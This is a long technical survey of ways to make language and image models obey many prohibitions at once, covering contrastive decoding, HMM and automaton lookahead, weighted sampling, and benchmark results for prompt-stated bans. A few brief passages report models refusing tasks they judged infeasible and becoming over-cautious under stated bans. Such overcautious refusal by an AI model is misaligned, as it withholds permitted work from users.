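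That doesn't protect against very unlikely tokens, however. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted a small language model's log-probabilities from a large one's to remove the small model's faults, such as repetition. In a passage about Barack Obama's early life, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. Both are practically zero, but their ratio is 37,500, so "NetMessage" got the highest score.

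One subtraction is harmless while the base model is still in the formula. At α = 1, the score of "NetMessage" is 3 in a billion times 37,500, or about 0.0001. But if a second subtracted model gave the token the same low probability as the first, its score would be multiplied by 37,500 again and reach 4.2. A sensible token to which all the models give a probability of 0.1 would score only 0.1. Two bans that have nothing to do with "NetMessage" would make it about 42 times as likely as the sensible token. Vocabularies contain many thousands of unlikely tokens, and each has more chances to be boosted this way as more models are subtracted.

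To prevent this, Li and colleagues added a plausibility cut-off, which excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the large model's most likely token. Without it, the method's score for resemblance to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. DExperts similarly removes the base model's unlikely tokens before combining the logits. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still describes contrastive decoding with such a cut-off.

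The cut-off over-excludes by removing unlikely but permitted words. It can also disable a ban when the base model strongly favors the forbidden word. If the base model gives that word a probability of 95%, every other token falls below the cut-off of a tenth of that. The forbidden word is then the only candidate left, so it appears every time, however many models the operator subtracts.

Dekoninck and colleagues instead penalise only the tokens that are more likely under the undesired model than under the base model. All other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so a token like "NetMessage" cannot overtake them. The researchers tested this method on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the forum 4chan. With Pythia-12b as the base model, plain subtraction lowered average toxicity from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4. The selective method lowered toxicity to 0.170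 and left perplexity at 22.9.

Even so, the penalty is far from exact conditioning. At the test's weight of 0.96, a token that is just 10% more likely under the toxic model than under the base model loses about nine-tenths of its probability. Many harmless words would meet that description. The test also subtracted only one undesired model, so it doesn't show how several would interact.

### When combined logits don't interfere

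Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, adapt Bradley and colleagues' theory of diffusion models to text. They take a base model and several specialised versions of it, and add each specialist's difference from the base in log probability to the base model's log probabilities. They prove that the specialists do not interfere with each other if at most one of them differs from the base model at any point in the text. The other differences are then zero, so the combined model follows the specialist that differs, or the base model if none does.

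The theorem concerns added skills. In Kumar and colleagues' simplest test, one model replaced every A with K, another replaced every M with B, and the combined model made both replacements without error. They also combined a mathematics model and a coding model, both based on Gemma 2 2B. The combined model solved 30.5% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 24.4% for the coding model alone, but it scored 41.2% on school mathematics, compared with 50.2% for the mathematics model. When they combined more than two specialized models, quality dropped sharply, and the combined model often kept producing gibberish after finishing its answer. They suspect that the specialized models' predictions conflicted about where the answer should end.

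To apply the theorem to prohibitions, we can let each specialist be the base model conditioned on one ban. The theorem's condition then fails almost immediately, because exact conditioning changes token probabilities long before a forbidden word could appear. In the three-digit example, a ban on "11" raises the correct probability of starting with 0 from 1/2 to 3/5, and a ban on "101" raises it to 4/7, so both specialists differ from the base model at the first token.

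Kumar and colleagues also offer a version for abstract features, such as writing styles, that don't occupy separate parts of the text. The proof for this version treats combining the models token by token as equivalent to multiplying their probabilities for whole texts. The two methods can give different results because the token-by-token method rescales the probabilities at every step.

Suppose a base model writes two random binary digits. One specialist applies a soft ban on repeated digits, reducing them from 50% to 10% of outputs, and another does the same for strings that end in 0. The two features are independent in the base model, so under the correct combination, 19% of outputs would break at least one ban. About 82% would start with 0, since 01 is the only string that satisfies both bans. But neither specialist alone changes the probabilities for the first digit, so the token-by-token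 combination starts with 1 half the time. Every string that starts with 1 breaks a ban, and in total 51% of outputs break at least one.

Evidence from a different method also suggests that attributes often share features. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) controls diffusion language models by changing internal features associated with each attribute. When it selected 20 features per attribute, the sets were completely separate for only 20 of 42 pairs of attributes, though no pair shared more than five features. Attributes in a ban list such as "violent", "gory" and "cruel" would probably share more.

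## Can a language model follow a long ban list without distorting the rest?

What local masking leaves out is the chance that the finished text will obey the list. With that factor included, the correct probability of each next token x is proportional to

p(x | text so far) × P(the finished text breaks no ban | text so far, x).

The language model supplies the first factor. Masking replaces the second with 1 if the text can still end without breaking a ban, and with 0 otherwise.

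*AdapTrack* gives an example that amounts to a single ban. A programmer wants the rank of a matrix in PyTorch, a software library. The model assigns a probability of 57.4% to "matrix_rank", a function that the current version of PyTorch no longer has. The correct function, "linalg.matrix_rank", has 19.2%, and "matrix_power", which does something else, has 0.2%. Masking blocks "rank" only after the model has written "matrix_", and "power" is then the most likely continuation left. This raises the probability of "matrix_power" to 57.7%.

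The second factor is impractical to compute exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 continuations of 20 tokens. Researchers have tried estimating it with a simpler model, and correcting the errors from masking afterwards. In principle, both approaches can handle long lists of banned phrases, but the experiments below mostly tested other kinds of constraint.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

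A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a much simpler text generator than a language model. It moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states, and its current state alone determines how likely it is to write each token. Engineers can train one on text sampled from a language model so that it roughly imitates that model. The HMM writes poor prose, but a short calculation gives the exact probability that it will avoid a banned word.

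Suppose an HMM has two hidden states, "calm" and "angry". At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches, and then writes a token. A banned slur makes up 1% of the tokens in the calm state and 20% in the angry one. With one token left, the chance of avoiding the slur is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 97.1% from the calm state and 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 81.9% from the angry one. The calculation for each longer text reuses the results for the text one token shorter. With two tokens left, for example, the chance from the calm state is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.971 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.819 = 93.1%.

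| Tokens left | Chance of no slur, from "calm" | Chance of no slur, from "angry" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 68.6% |
| 5 | 78.4% | 44.9% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 27.5% |

Suppose the language model is equally likely to write "sighed" or "snarled", with ten tokens to follow. If "sighed" leaves the HMM in its calm state and "snarled" moves it to its angry state, multiplying by the last row makes "sighed" twice as likely as "snarled". Masking would leave them equally likely, since neither word is banned.

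A ban on a phrase also requires some memory of the preceding tokens, which a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) provides. A DFA has a fixed set of states and moves to exactly one next state for each token it reads. For a banned phrase, the states record how much of the phrase the latest tokens match, and a complete match leads to a "broken" state that the DFA cannot leave.

Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, combined the two in a system called Ctrl-G. It calculates the chance of success for every pair of hidden state z and automaton state s. With k tokens left, this is

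C_k(z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′|z) Σ_w P(w|z′) C_(k−1)(z′, s′),

where w runs over the vocabulary and s′ is the automaton state after reading w. When no tokens are left, C is 0 if the text has broken a ban and 1 otherwise. Ctrl-G fills in this table once for each set of constraints and looks up the values during generation. The time it needs is proportional to nmh², for a text of n tokens, an automaton with m connections between states, and an HMM with h hidden states. Changing the constraints requires a new table but no new training.

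An earlier system, GeLaTo, could only require keywords to appear. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) found in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* that GeLaTo's text improved as the HMM learned to imitate the language model better. The computation doubles with each required keyword because GeLaTo must track which ones are still missing.

Ctrl-G met every phrase and length requirement when it continued stories or inserted text into them. GPT-4, given only instructions, met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. But Ctrl-G generated 128 candidates each time and kept the most probable one, and GeLaTo also searched for probable texts instead of sampling. These experiments therefore tested whether the systems could produce one good text, not whether permitted texts kept their relative frequencies.

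### How the automaton grows with the list

Bans on fixed phrases are easy to combine. A single automaton can detect all the phrases using a starting state and one state for each prefix of a banned phrase. It therefore needs at most one more state than the total number of tokens in the phrases. For 8,000 phrases of three tokens each, the limit is 24,001 states. The longest list that Paech and colleagues tried with their Antislop sampler also had 8,000 phrases.

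That can still take a lot of computation. Ctrl-G's HMM has 32,768 hidden states, so a text of 100 tokens would need a table with up to 79 billion entries. The number of connections can also grow faster than the number of states, because the next token could begin any phrase on the list, whatever the current state. If every phrase starts with a different token, doubling the list roughly quadruples the connections. A program could avoid much of this work by computing once the connections that all states share. The list also needs more entries than there are banned phrases, because several token sequences can spell the same word.

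Other kinds of ban can multiply the number of states. Suppose an operator allows each of 20 words at most once. The automaton for a single word needs three states: not yet used, used once, and rule broken. An automaton for all 20 rules must track which words have appeared, which takes a separate state for each of the 2^20 combinations, or about a million.

Nondeterministic finite automata (NFAs) can be much smaller than equivalent deterministic ones (DFAs). An NFA may have several possible next states for the same token, and it accepts a text if any path through them succeeds. Dang and colleagues built an NFA with 31,858 states for the grammar of SQL, a database language, but ran out of memory trying to build the equivalent DFA.

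One text may have several successful paths, so adding up the paths can count it more than once. Counting the accepted texts exactly is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, estimate the count instead. Their system, NFA-LM, works backwards from the end of the text and keeps a random sample of successful continuations for each pair of hidden state and automaton state. It prevents double counting by using a fixed ordering of the automaton's states to assign each continuation to a single path.

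They tested it on 500 patterns involving up to 20 keywords, such as "some keyword appears on both sides of the word 'and'". The table gives the results for the language model Gemma-4-E2B. Another language model graded the quality of the successful texts from 1 to 4.

| Method | Pattern satisfied | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Masking | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
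| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed when its automaton was too large for the time limit or the available memory, so its quality score comes from the smaller problems. Masking was fast, but its output sometimes didn't satisfy the pattern until the very end. In one case, the word "end" was repeated dozens of times to fill the space.

With high probability, each of NFA-LM's estimates is within a chosen relative error ε of the HMM's exact answer. For the distribution of whole texts, the distance is guaranteed to be at most nε, where n is the number of tokens. The experiment used ε = 0.1 and up to 64 tokens, so this bound reaches 6.4, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. In practice, the largest error in the estimates was about 0.3% on the 232 patterns for which Sun and Meel could compute the exact answer.

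NFA-LM needs an automaton that accepts the permitted texts, and for some bans this automaton is large even when it is nondeterministic. In the example of 20 words, an NFA can recognise the forbidden texts with 22 states, but any NFA for the permitted texts needs at least 2^20. A program could instead estimate the chance of breaking a ban and subtract it from 1. This would work well if violations were rare. But if the true chance of a violation is 95%, a 10% relative error could put the estimated chance of success anywhere from 0% to 14.5%, when the true chance is 5%.

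### What the simpler model forgets

Even an exact calculation with the HMM gives only an estimate for the language model. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how little an ordinary HMM uses the preceding text. After "they fired the coach after just one", the next word is quite likely to be "season" or "game". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed the HMM's predictions.

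They also prove that an HMM can carry forward only as much information as its choice of hidden state can hold, which is at most 15 bits for 32,768 states. The HMMs in Sun and Meel's experiment had 128 states, so they could carry at most 7 bits, about enough for one keyboard character.

The proposed remedy, a neural HMM, uses the language model's internal representation of the text to set the probabilities of the hidden states. The HMM still looks ahead, so the calculation stays exact and the table remains reusable. Memory is still limited, but the model uses it better. Perplexity fell by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token.

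Errors in the HMM matter only if they differ between candidate tokens. If it underestimates every token's chance of success by half, the error disappears when the sampler rescales the probabilities to sum to one. None of these teams measured how far the remaining errors move the output from the exact target.

### Correcting masked drafts with weights

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the distortion from masking without a second model. Here the particles are drafts of a text. At every step, the method multiplies each draft's weight by Z, the total probability the language model assigned to the permitted tokens. This cancels the factor of 1/Z that masking introduces.

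In the earlier example, where a slur follows "He called her a" 90% of the time, about ten of 100 masked drafts would start with those words, and the next step would reduce their weights to 0.1 each. Together they would count as one draft against the other 90, which gives them the correct share of 1.1%. The result approaches the exact target as the number of drafts grows. With a single draft, there is no other weight to compare, so the output is the same as under masking.

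If only a separate program can check whether a token breaks a rule, computing Z may take more than 100,000 checks per step. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with adaptive weighted rejection sampling. It draws tokens from the language model and removes any forbidden ones from the pool until it draws a permitted one, which becomes the next token. It then continues drawing until it gets a permitted token again, just to estimate Z as

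(1 − ψ) / (r + 1),

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens removed before the first success and r is the number removed in both rounds. In the example, where the only options are the slur and "genius", the estimate is 0.05 in 90% of cases, 0.5 in 9% and 1 in 1%. The average is exactly 0.1, the true value of Z, and a correct average is enough for sequential Monte Carlo to converge.

The method usually checked only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, it was about 50 times as fast as checking the whole vocabulary. The speedup would be smaller for a plain list of banned phrases, because software can look up the forbidden tokens directly. With five drafts, adding the weights raised the rate of valid output from 78.1% to 90.3% on a structured-data task and accuracy from 18.0% to 52.8% on a planning task. It made no real difference on two other tasks, where the checker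 could already identify exactly which partial texts had a legal ending. Lipkin and colleagues measured success on the tasks, not the distance from the target distribution.

Dang and colleagues use an HMM and an automaton to choose better tokens for the drafts, then use the weights to correct the HMM's errors. With enough drafts, the result is exact even if the HMM is poor. They tested this on requests to call software functions, with rejection sampling as the reference. With 16 drafts, accuracy was 69.7% for masking, 71.5% for an HMM with 1,024 states and 71.6% for one with 16,384. The larger HMM helped more with only two drafts, when accuracy was 68.6% for the smaller HMM and 69.2% for the larger. Compared with unconstrained generation, each token took 3.1 times as long with the smaller HMM and 10.2 times as long with the larger.

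Looking ahead can also reduce accuracy when nothing corrects it. On SQL queries, the HMM version was less accurate than masking with a single draft (56.2% against 59.8%) but more accurate with eight (69.1% against 67.2%). One likely reason is that the method counts a text once for every successful path through its NFA, an error that only the weights remove.

### Rewriting the text

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* applies Markov chain Monte Carlo to whole texts. The sampler starts with a complete text generated under masking. At each step, it keeps an opening stretch, rewrites the rest under masking, and decides at random whether to accept the new version. If it rewrites everything, the general formula for accepting a new text x′ in place of x simplifies to

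min(1, A(x′) / A(x)),

where A is the product of the Z values along the text. The surviving mass cancels out, so the sampler doesn't need to know it.

In the running example, "He called her a genius" has an A of 0.1, while sentences that never come near a ban have an A of 1. The sampler therefore accepts a proposal to replace one of those sentences with "He called her a genius" only 10% of the time, but always accepts the reverse change. That sentence's share of the output falls from 10% to 1.9% after one step and 1.2% after two, close to the correct 1.1%.

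Every version of the sampler obeys the rules, and the distance from the target shrinks towards zero with more steps, as long as each step has some chance of rewriting the whole text. The experiments used grammars for formulas, program conditions and sentence structure. After ten steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unconstrained model was 5.1 times lower than under masking when the sampler rewrote everything, and 2.1 to 2.4 times lower when it kept part of the text. Even a perfect sampler can't reduce this divergence to zero, so if the estimates are accurate, these ratios understate how much closer the output came to the target.

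Ten steps of the rewriting method require up to eleven drafts, written one after another. If more than about 9% of the base model's outputs obey the list, rejection sampling needs fewer drafts on average and has no remaining error. The rewriting method is more useful for strict constraints, such as a grammar for database tests that only 2 of 500 ordinary outputs satisfied.

A sampler can also go back and change an earlier choice before it finishes the text. *AdapTrack* initially treats every opening as able to lead to a legal text, and lowers its estimate whenever it finds forbidden continuations. It then keeps its earlier choice with a probability equal to the new probability of that choice divided by the old one. In the PyTorch example, the probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.5% to 0.55%, so the sampler keeps that start only about 0.9% of the time.

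AdapTrack's rule fixes the problem with Antislop's simpler backtracking. In the earlier story where "catatonic" was banned, it gives "cat" a probability of 25% and "dog" 75%, exactly matching the target.

### Requirements and bans

None of these experiments used a long ban list.

| Method | What the tests constrained | Reported distance from the exact target |
|---|---|---|
| GeLaTo | Required keywords | None |
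| Ctrl-G | Required phrases, text length, filling gaps | None |
| Neural HMM | Required keywords, toxicity | None |
| NFA-LM | Keyword patterns | Error relative to the HMM only |
| Adaptive weighted rejection | SQL, structured data, planning goals, molecules, text patterns | None, only task results |
| HMM with weighted drafts | Function calls, SQL, required keywords | None, only accuracy compared with rejection sampling |
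| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Grammars | Divergence 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than masking |
| AdapTrack | Program code and other formal languages | Lower divergence than earlier methods |

Zhang, Kung and colleagues mention banning a set of bad words only as a possible future use of Ctrl-G. Their method should work for this, but their results may not carry over directly. Requiring five given words rules out nearly everything a model would normally write, whereas banning 8,000 rare phrases may leave most outputs untouched. The chance of satisfying the ban would then be close to 1 for most tokens, so errors in the HMM would probably distort the output less. But the tables would be far larger than those for a handful of keywords.

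### Bans on meaning

An automaton can recognise a word such as "knife" but not, in practice, every threat. For toxicity, Yidou-Weng and colleagues replaced the automaton with a simple classifier that gives each token a weight and multiplies the weights. An HMM can look ahead with this kind of classifier as easily as with a banned word.

The neural HMM lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's output from 0.254 to 0.015 and added only 14% to the running time. Variety barely changed, though perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8. An ordinary HMM did almost as well, with an average toxicity of 0.016, so the better memory contributed little here. The simple classifier weighs each word separately, so it can't detect when harmless words together form a threat, or when a text quotes an insult to condemn it.

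Sequential Monte Carlo and Markov chain Monte Carlo can use any test a program can run, including a neural classifier applied to the whole text. But if the classifier works only on finished texts, it can't guide the choice of earlier tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo then reduces to rejection sampling, because it has to finish every draft before it can discard the bad ones.

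## Do models obey many prohibitions that are only stated in the prompt?

Most people who use a language model can't edit its logits or run a second model beside it, so they write their bans into the prompt. The model learned to follow instructions from examples, and nothing guarantees that "Write a story without knives, blood or police" produces the same distribution of stories as "Write a story" would after discarding every story that contains any of the three. We can only measure how close the two distributions are, and nearly all the measurements so far concern leakage, meaning banned content that still appears.

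### Up to twelve instructions at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests 15 language models on a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. For each prompt, the model must write a short text that obeys one to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a given letter. Fixed rules check every answer, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement.

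The average chance of obeying any one constraint fell steadily as the list grew. With k constraints it was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

which gives 41% for a list of eight. The models obeyed all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but even its rate of full compliance dropped below 50% at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, this happened at three or fewer.

These limits have been rising quickly. GPT-5.2 fell below 50% at two constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro at three and GPT-5.5 at seven. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell below 50% at two, Claude 4.6 Opus at three and Claude 4.7 Opus at six, although Claude 4.7 Opus had a larger token allowance. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus were the newest models tested, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the best current model can probably handle more constraints.

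### Accumulation and interference

Small failure rates can accumulate over a long list of bans. If a model obeys each of ten bans 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it obeys all ten only 60% of the time. Bans can also interfere with each other, so that adding one makes the model worse at obeying another. If the longer list lowers each rate from 95% to 90%, the model obeys all ten only 35% of the time.

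Vasileva attributes the collapse to the accumulation of separate failures, because failures on different constraints were nearly independent. The correlation between failures on two constraints in the same list averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks both a required sentence count and an acrostic.

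But this calculation compares lists of the same length, so it misses any decline that affects every constraint as the list grows. GPT-5.5 obeyed 98.4% of constraints given alone and 83.8% of those in lists of seven. If its rate had stayed at 98.4%, accumulation would have left about 89% of its answers to seven-item lists fully compliant, but fewer than half were. Most of its decline therefore came from interference, which was spread across the whole list rather than concentrated in particular pairs.

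Limited room to reason may explain part of this. Most models could write no more than 4,096 tokens per answer, including any reasoning. With a larger token allowance, DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit rose from three constraints to five. Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference. Allowing five attempts raised the limit by one or two constraints, about two-fifths of the gain that independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to repeat the same failure.

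Even if constraints are nearly independent, we can't estimate the joint rate by multiplying average rates. Eight constraints at 40.7% each would give a joint rate of 0.08%, far below the measured 5.7%. The average includes strong and weak models and easy and hard lists, and most of the successes come from the strong models and easy lists.

Other constraints conflict more directly. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models business writing tasks with up to 20 constraints. For nearly all the models, meeting a readability target was negatively correlated with using required keywords, probably because the keywords made the text harder to read. Bans could conflict in the same way if each one rules out the obvious replacement for something another bans.

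### How the prohibitions did

Most of the 36 constraint types in Vasileva's benchmark are requirements, so its headline figures are weak evidence of how well models obey prohibitions. The first five rows of this table are prohibitions, and the rest are requirements for comparison.

| Constraint | Obeyed when alone | Obeyed on average, all list lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
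| Avoid digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Never repeat a two-word sequence | 51% | 52% |
| Never repeat a word | 47% | 28% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Start every sentence with a given letter | 93% | 48% |

Compliance with the ban on a word fell the least of all 36 types, and models still obeyed it 87% of the time in lists of eight or more. The ban on a letter was much harder to obey, with 45% compliance in those longer lists, but compliance with it also barely fell. But compliance with the ban on repeating any word, which requires the model to keep track of everything it has written, fell about as steeply as for many requirements.

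Of GPT-5.5's 58 failures on the letter ban, 50 were refusals in which the model used the forbidden letter while explaining why the task was infeasible.

Failures on the word ban and the letter ban were almost uncorrelated (−0.039). But each type of ban appears at most once in a list, so the benchmark never bans two words together. If the 87% rate applied independently to each word, a model would obey a list of five banned words only 50% of the time.

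Models did better in a direct test. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had two small open-weight models play Taboo in Italian, using 194 cards. Players must describe a word without using five closely related words or anything derived from them. When the prompt didn't mention the bans, 25% to 34% of descriptions were valid. Stating them raised this to 91% for Gemma 3 4B and 97% for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, but only 72% for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. Stating the bans therefore had a large effect on words that the models would otherwise have used often.

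The experiment also gives weak evidence that models exclude more than they need to when the prompt states the bans. The team had both models guess the word from each description, including their own. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, the right word was among its top ten guesses for 11.3% of cards if the prompt had stated the bans, and for 17.0% if software had blocked the words during generation. When gpt-oss-20b guessed from the same descriptions, the figures were 3.6% and 8.8%. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructed models become overly cautious and leave out useful information. However, each gap is only about ten cards, and a description can be useful even if the exact target wouldn't make it likely.

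### Bans on style and meaning

Models seem to obey bans on named words better than bans on style or meaning. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion whose prompt forbade poetic language and listed particular words to avoid. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, than in text the same system wrote without the ban. The prompt also forbade ellipses, but 13.0% of the companion's replies contained one. The unrestricted text served a different purpose, so the ban may not explain the whole difference in word use.

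Purpura and colleagues found a similar contrast. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided listed keywords more than 99% of the time, while the five open-weight models did so 75% to 91% of the time. The models followed a ban on superlatives without evidence, such as calling a product "the best", only 66% to 79% of the time, and the two commercial models did no better than the others.

The order of the list also mattered. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models were more likely to obey constraints near the beginning, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude were more likely to obey later ones. The intended distribution doesn't depend on the order, so these models can't have been sampling from it. Vasileva also shuffled the lists but found almost no effect of position, so the size of the effect may depend on the constraints and models.

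### When naming a word makes it more likely

To ban a word in a prompt, the user usually has to write it there, and this can backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, took 2,500 questions with a natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and measured the probability of that answer with and without an instruction not to use it. Rana tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. The figures here come from a revised version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first.

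The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word's initial probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. Rana then counted a question as a success if the model's most likely answer under the ban avoided the word, and as a failure otherwise. The table shows the average change in the word's probability, in percentage points.

| Probability without the ban | Change in successes | Change in failures |
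|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | −2 (942 questions) | +41 (62 questions) |
| 80% or more | −90 (465 questions) | −19 (438 questions) |

Part of the gap follows from the definition, since a word can be the model's top answer only if it is still fairly likely. But the definition doesn't explain the increase in the top row. Across the whole experiment, naming the word raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about 16% of all questions.

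On questions where the word was likely, the ban lowered its probability by about 56 percentage points on average. Where the word was unlikely, the ban slightly raised its average probability, because large increases in a few cases outweighed small decreases in the rest. This is a concern for long ban lists, which consist mostly of things that any particular output was unlikely to contain. If other models behave similarly, many entries would do little good and a few would do harm. The experiment tested only one ban at a time and one-word answers, so it doesn't establish this for longer lists or texts.

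Rana also looked for the cause inside the model. The model's attention to the instruction was nearly identical in successes and failures, so the failures didn't come from overlooking the words "Do not". The difference appeared in the last few of its 28 layers, where some components raise the probability of the natural answer, which is the forbidden word, and others lower it. In failures, the first effect was stronger and the second weaker. Rana then replaced the model's internal state in these layers with its state from the run without a ban. This made the forbidden word more likely in successes, as expected, but less likely in failures, which is causal evidence that the instruction itself had been promoting the word.

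Rana suggests banning a category instead, for example with "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test this. Such a prompt wouldn't need to name Paris, but it would also exclude every other city.

The surrounding text can also weaken a ban. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, placed other text after an instruction not to mention a concept. The concept rebounded immediately after the instruction, and more strongly when the added text was longer or related in meaning, but repetition helped the model suppress it.

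Mentioning a concept in a ban still has less effect than mentioning it normally. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily one could recover a concept from a model's internal state. Recovery was easiest after an ordinary mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress the concept, and much harder if the prompt never mentioned it. That last case is the right baseline for judging a ban, because the base distribution comes from a prompt without the ban.

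### Do image models obey bans better than requirements?

One report on an image model suggests the opposite. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (Cazzaniga, 2026) describes a method for writing professional image prompts, which typically list requirements and prohibitions, three to ten of each. The model obeyed 94% of the prohibitions and 91% of the requirements, and it obeyed a larger share of prohibitions in all five professional fields compared. Cazzaniga recommends rephrasing requirements as prohibitions where possible.

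The study's design can't support that advice. Cazzaniga wrote the prompts, judged the images and compiled the results afterwards from working sessions. No images were generated without the prohibitions for comparison, so we don't know how often the defects would have appeared anyway. One prompt for a living room forbade "fake HDR" and "unrealistic furniture", which a good image model might have avoided without being told. The requirements and prohibitions also differed in difficulty, which could easily explain a gap of three percentage points.

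These prohibitions were part of the ordinary prompt, so Cazzaniga's explanation of the result doesn't apply directly. It relies on how negative prompts work, where the sampler subtracts a separate prediction.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison, using matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Eleven models generated 211,200 images, and an image counted as correct only if every named object was present. Nine of the models did worse with a single negated statement than with a single positive one. For colour, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. A model that ignored "non-red" and drew cups in their usual colours would probably have scored much higher than 31.3%, so naming the colour seems to have made the models draw it. Accuracy hardly changed for statements about how near objects were to one another (45.8% versus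 43.2%). The test didn't include Gemini 3 Pro Image, which may handle negation better.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), another large test, compared prompts that requested a concept with prompts that negated it, using six image models. Depending on the model, the concept clearly appeared under both prompts in 8% to 19% of cases, but there were essentially no cases in which it appeared only under the negated prompt. For example, "a desk without a lamp" rarely produces a lamp when "a desk with a lamp" doesn't. This doesn't show whether the ban backfires, because the benchmark doesn't compare "a desk without a lamp" with plain "a desk".

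## How many prohibitions can be stacked before exact sampling becomes infeasible?

No fixed number of bans makes exact sampling infeasible. The running time of rejection sampling depends on the probability that an output violates none of the bans, and with 1,000 bans that probability can be close to one or close to zero. Methods that repair a violating output instead of discarding it can still be feasible when the probability is tiny, but only if each ban overlaps with few enough others.

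### How fast the surviving mass shrinks

Suppose each ban removes 1% of the base model's outputs, and the bans are independent. The surviving mass after m bans is then 0.99^m.

| Bans | Surviving mass | Average draws per accepted output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 152 |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | about 23,000 |

At four seconds per image, a generator with 1,000 such bans would take about 26 hours on average to produce each accepted image. The wait is also unpredictable. According to a formula in *Perfect Sampling for (Atomic) Lovász Local Lemma* (2021), the standard deviation of the number of draws is almost as large as the average when the average is large. About 5% of accepted images would take more than three times as long as the average.

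More outputs survive when the bans tend to exclude the same ones. If the 1,000 bans were 100 independent groups of ten exact synonyms, with each group excluding 1% of outputs, 36.6% of outputs would survive. Fewer survive when the bans don't overlap, and 100 such bans at 1% each would exclude every output.

When bans are independent and each is rarely broken, the share of base outputs that break none of them is roughly e^(−t), where t is the average number of bans that a base output breaks. A long list of rarely broken bans can therefore exclude few outputs. If each of 8,000 banned phrases appears in one output in 100,000, t is 0.08, and at least 92% of outputs survive however the phrases overlap.

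### Detector errors on a long list

Rejection sampling also needs a way to detect each violation. If 100 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of good outputs, independently, together they discard 63% of them. For the 100 bans in the table, this raises the average number of draws from 2.7 to 7.5.

If the detectors' errors are unrelated to an output's content, they only waste computing time. But suppose each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless portraits and 0.1% of harmless landscapes. After 100 detectors, 37% of the harmless portraits and 90% of the harmless landscapes remain, so landscapes become about 2.5 times as common relative to portraits as they should be. Most detectors also give the same result every time for the same picture, so a picture that one of them wrongly flags can never appear.

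To keep 99% of good outputs, each of the 100 detectors can wrongly flag only about one good output in 10,000. An operator can usually reach that rate by raising the detectors' thresholds, but the detectors will then miss more forbidden content, and these misses also accumulate as bans are added. If a detector misses 5% of what it should catch, and its ban covers 1% of outputs, about 0.05% of accepted outputs violate that ban. With 100 such bans, about 5% of accepted outputs violate at least one.

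### When each ban concerns only part of an output

Rejection sampling is wasteful when it discards an output with many parts because one part violates a ban. Suppose the output is an album of 100 independently generated pictures, and each picture has a 1% chance of violating each of ten bans. Rejecting whole albums until one passes would require generating about 23,000 albums, or 2.3 million pictures. Replacing only the pictures that violate a ban gives exactly the same distribution and requires generating about 111 pictures.

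This shortcut fails if some bans link the pictures. If consecutive pictures must not show the same person, replacing a picture that matches one neighbour can create a match with the other. With enough links, it isn't obvious that a permitted album exists.

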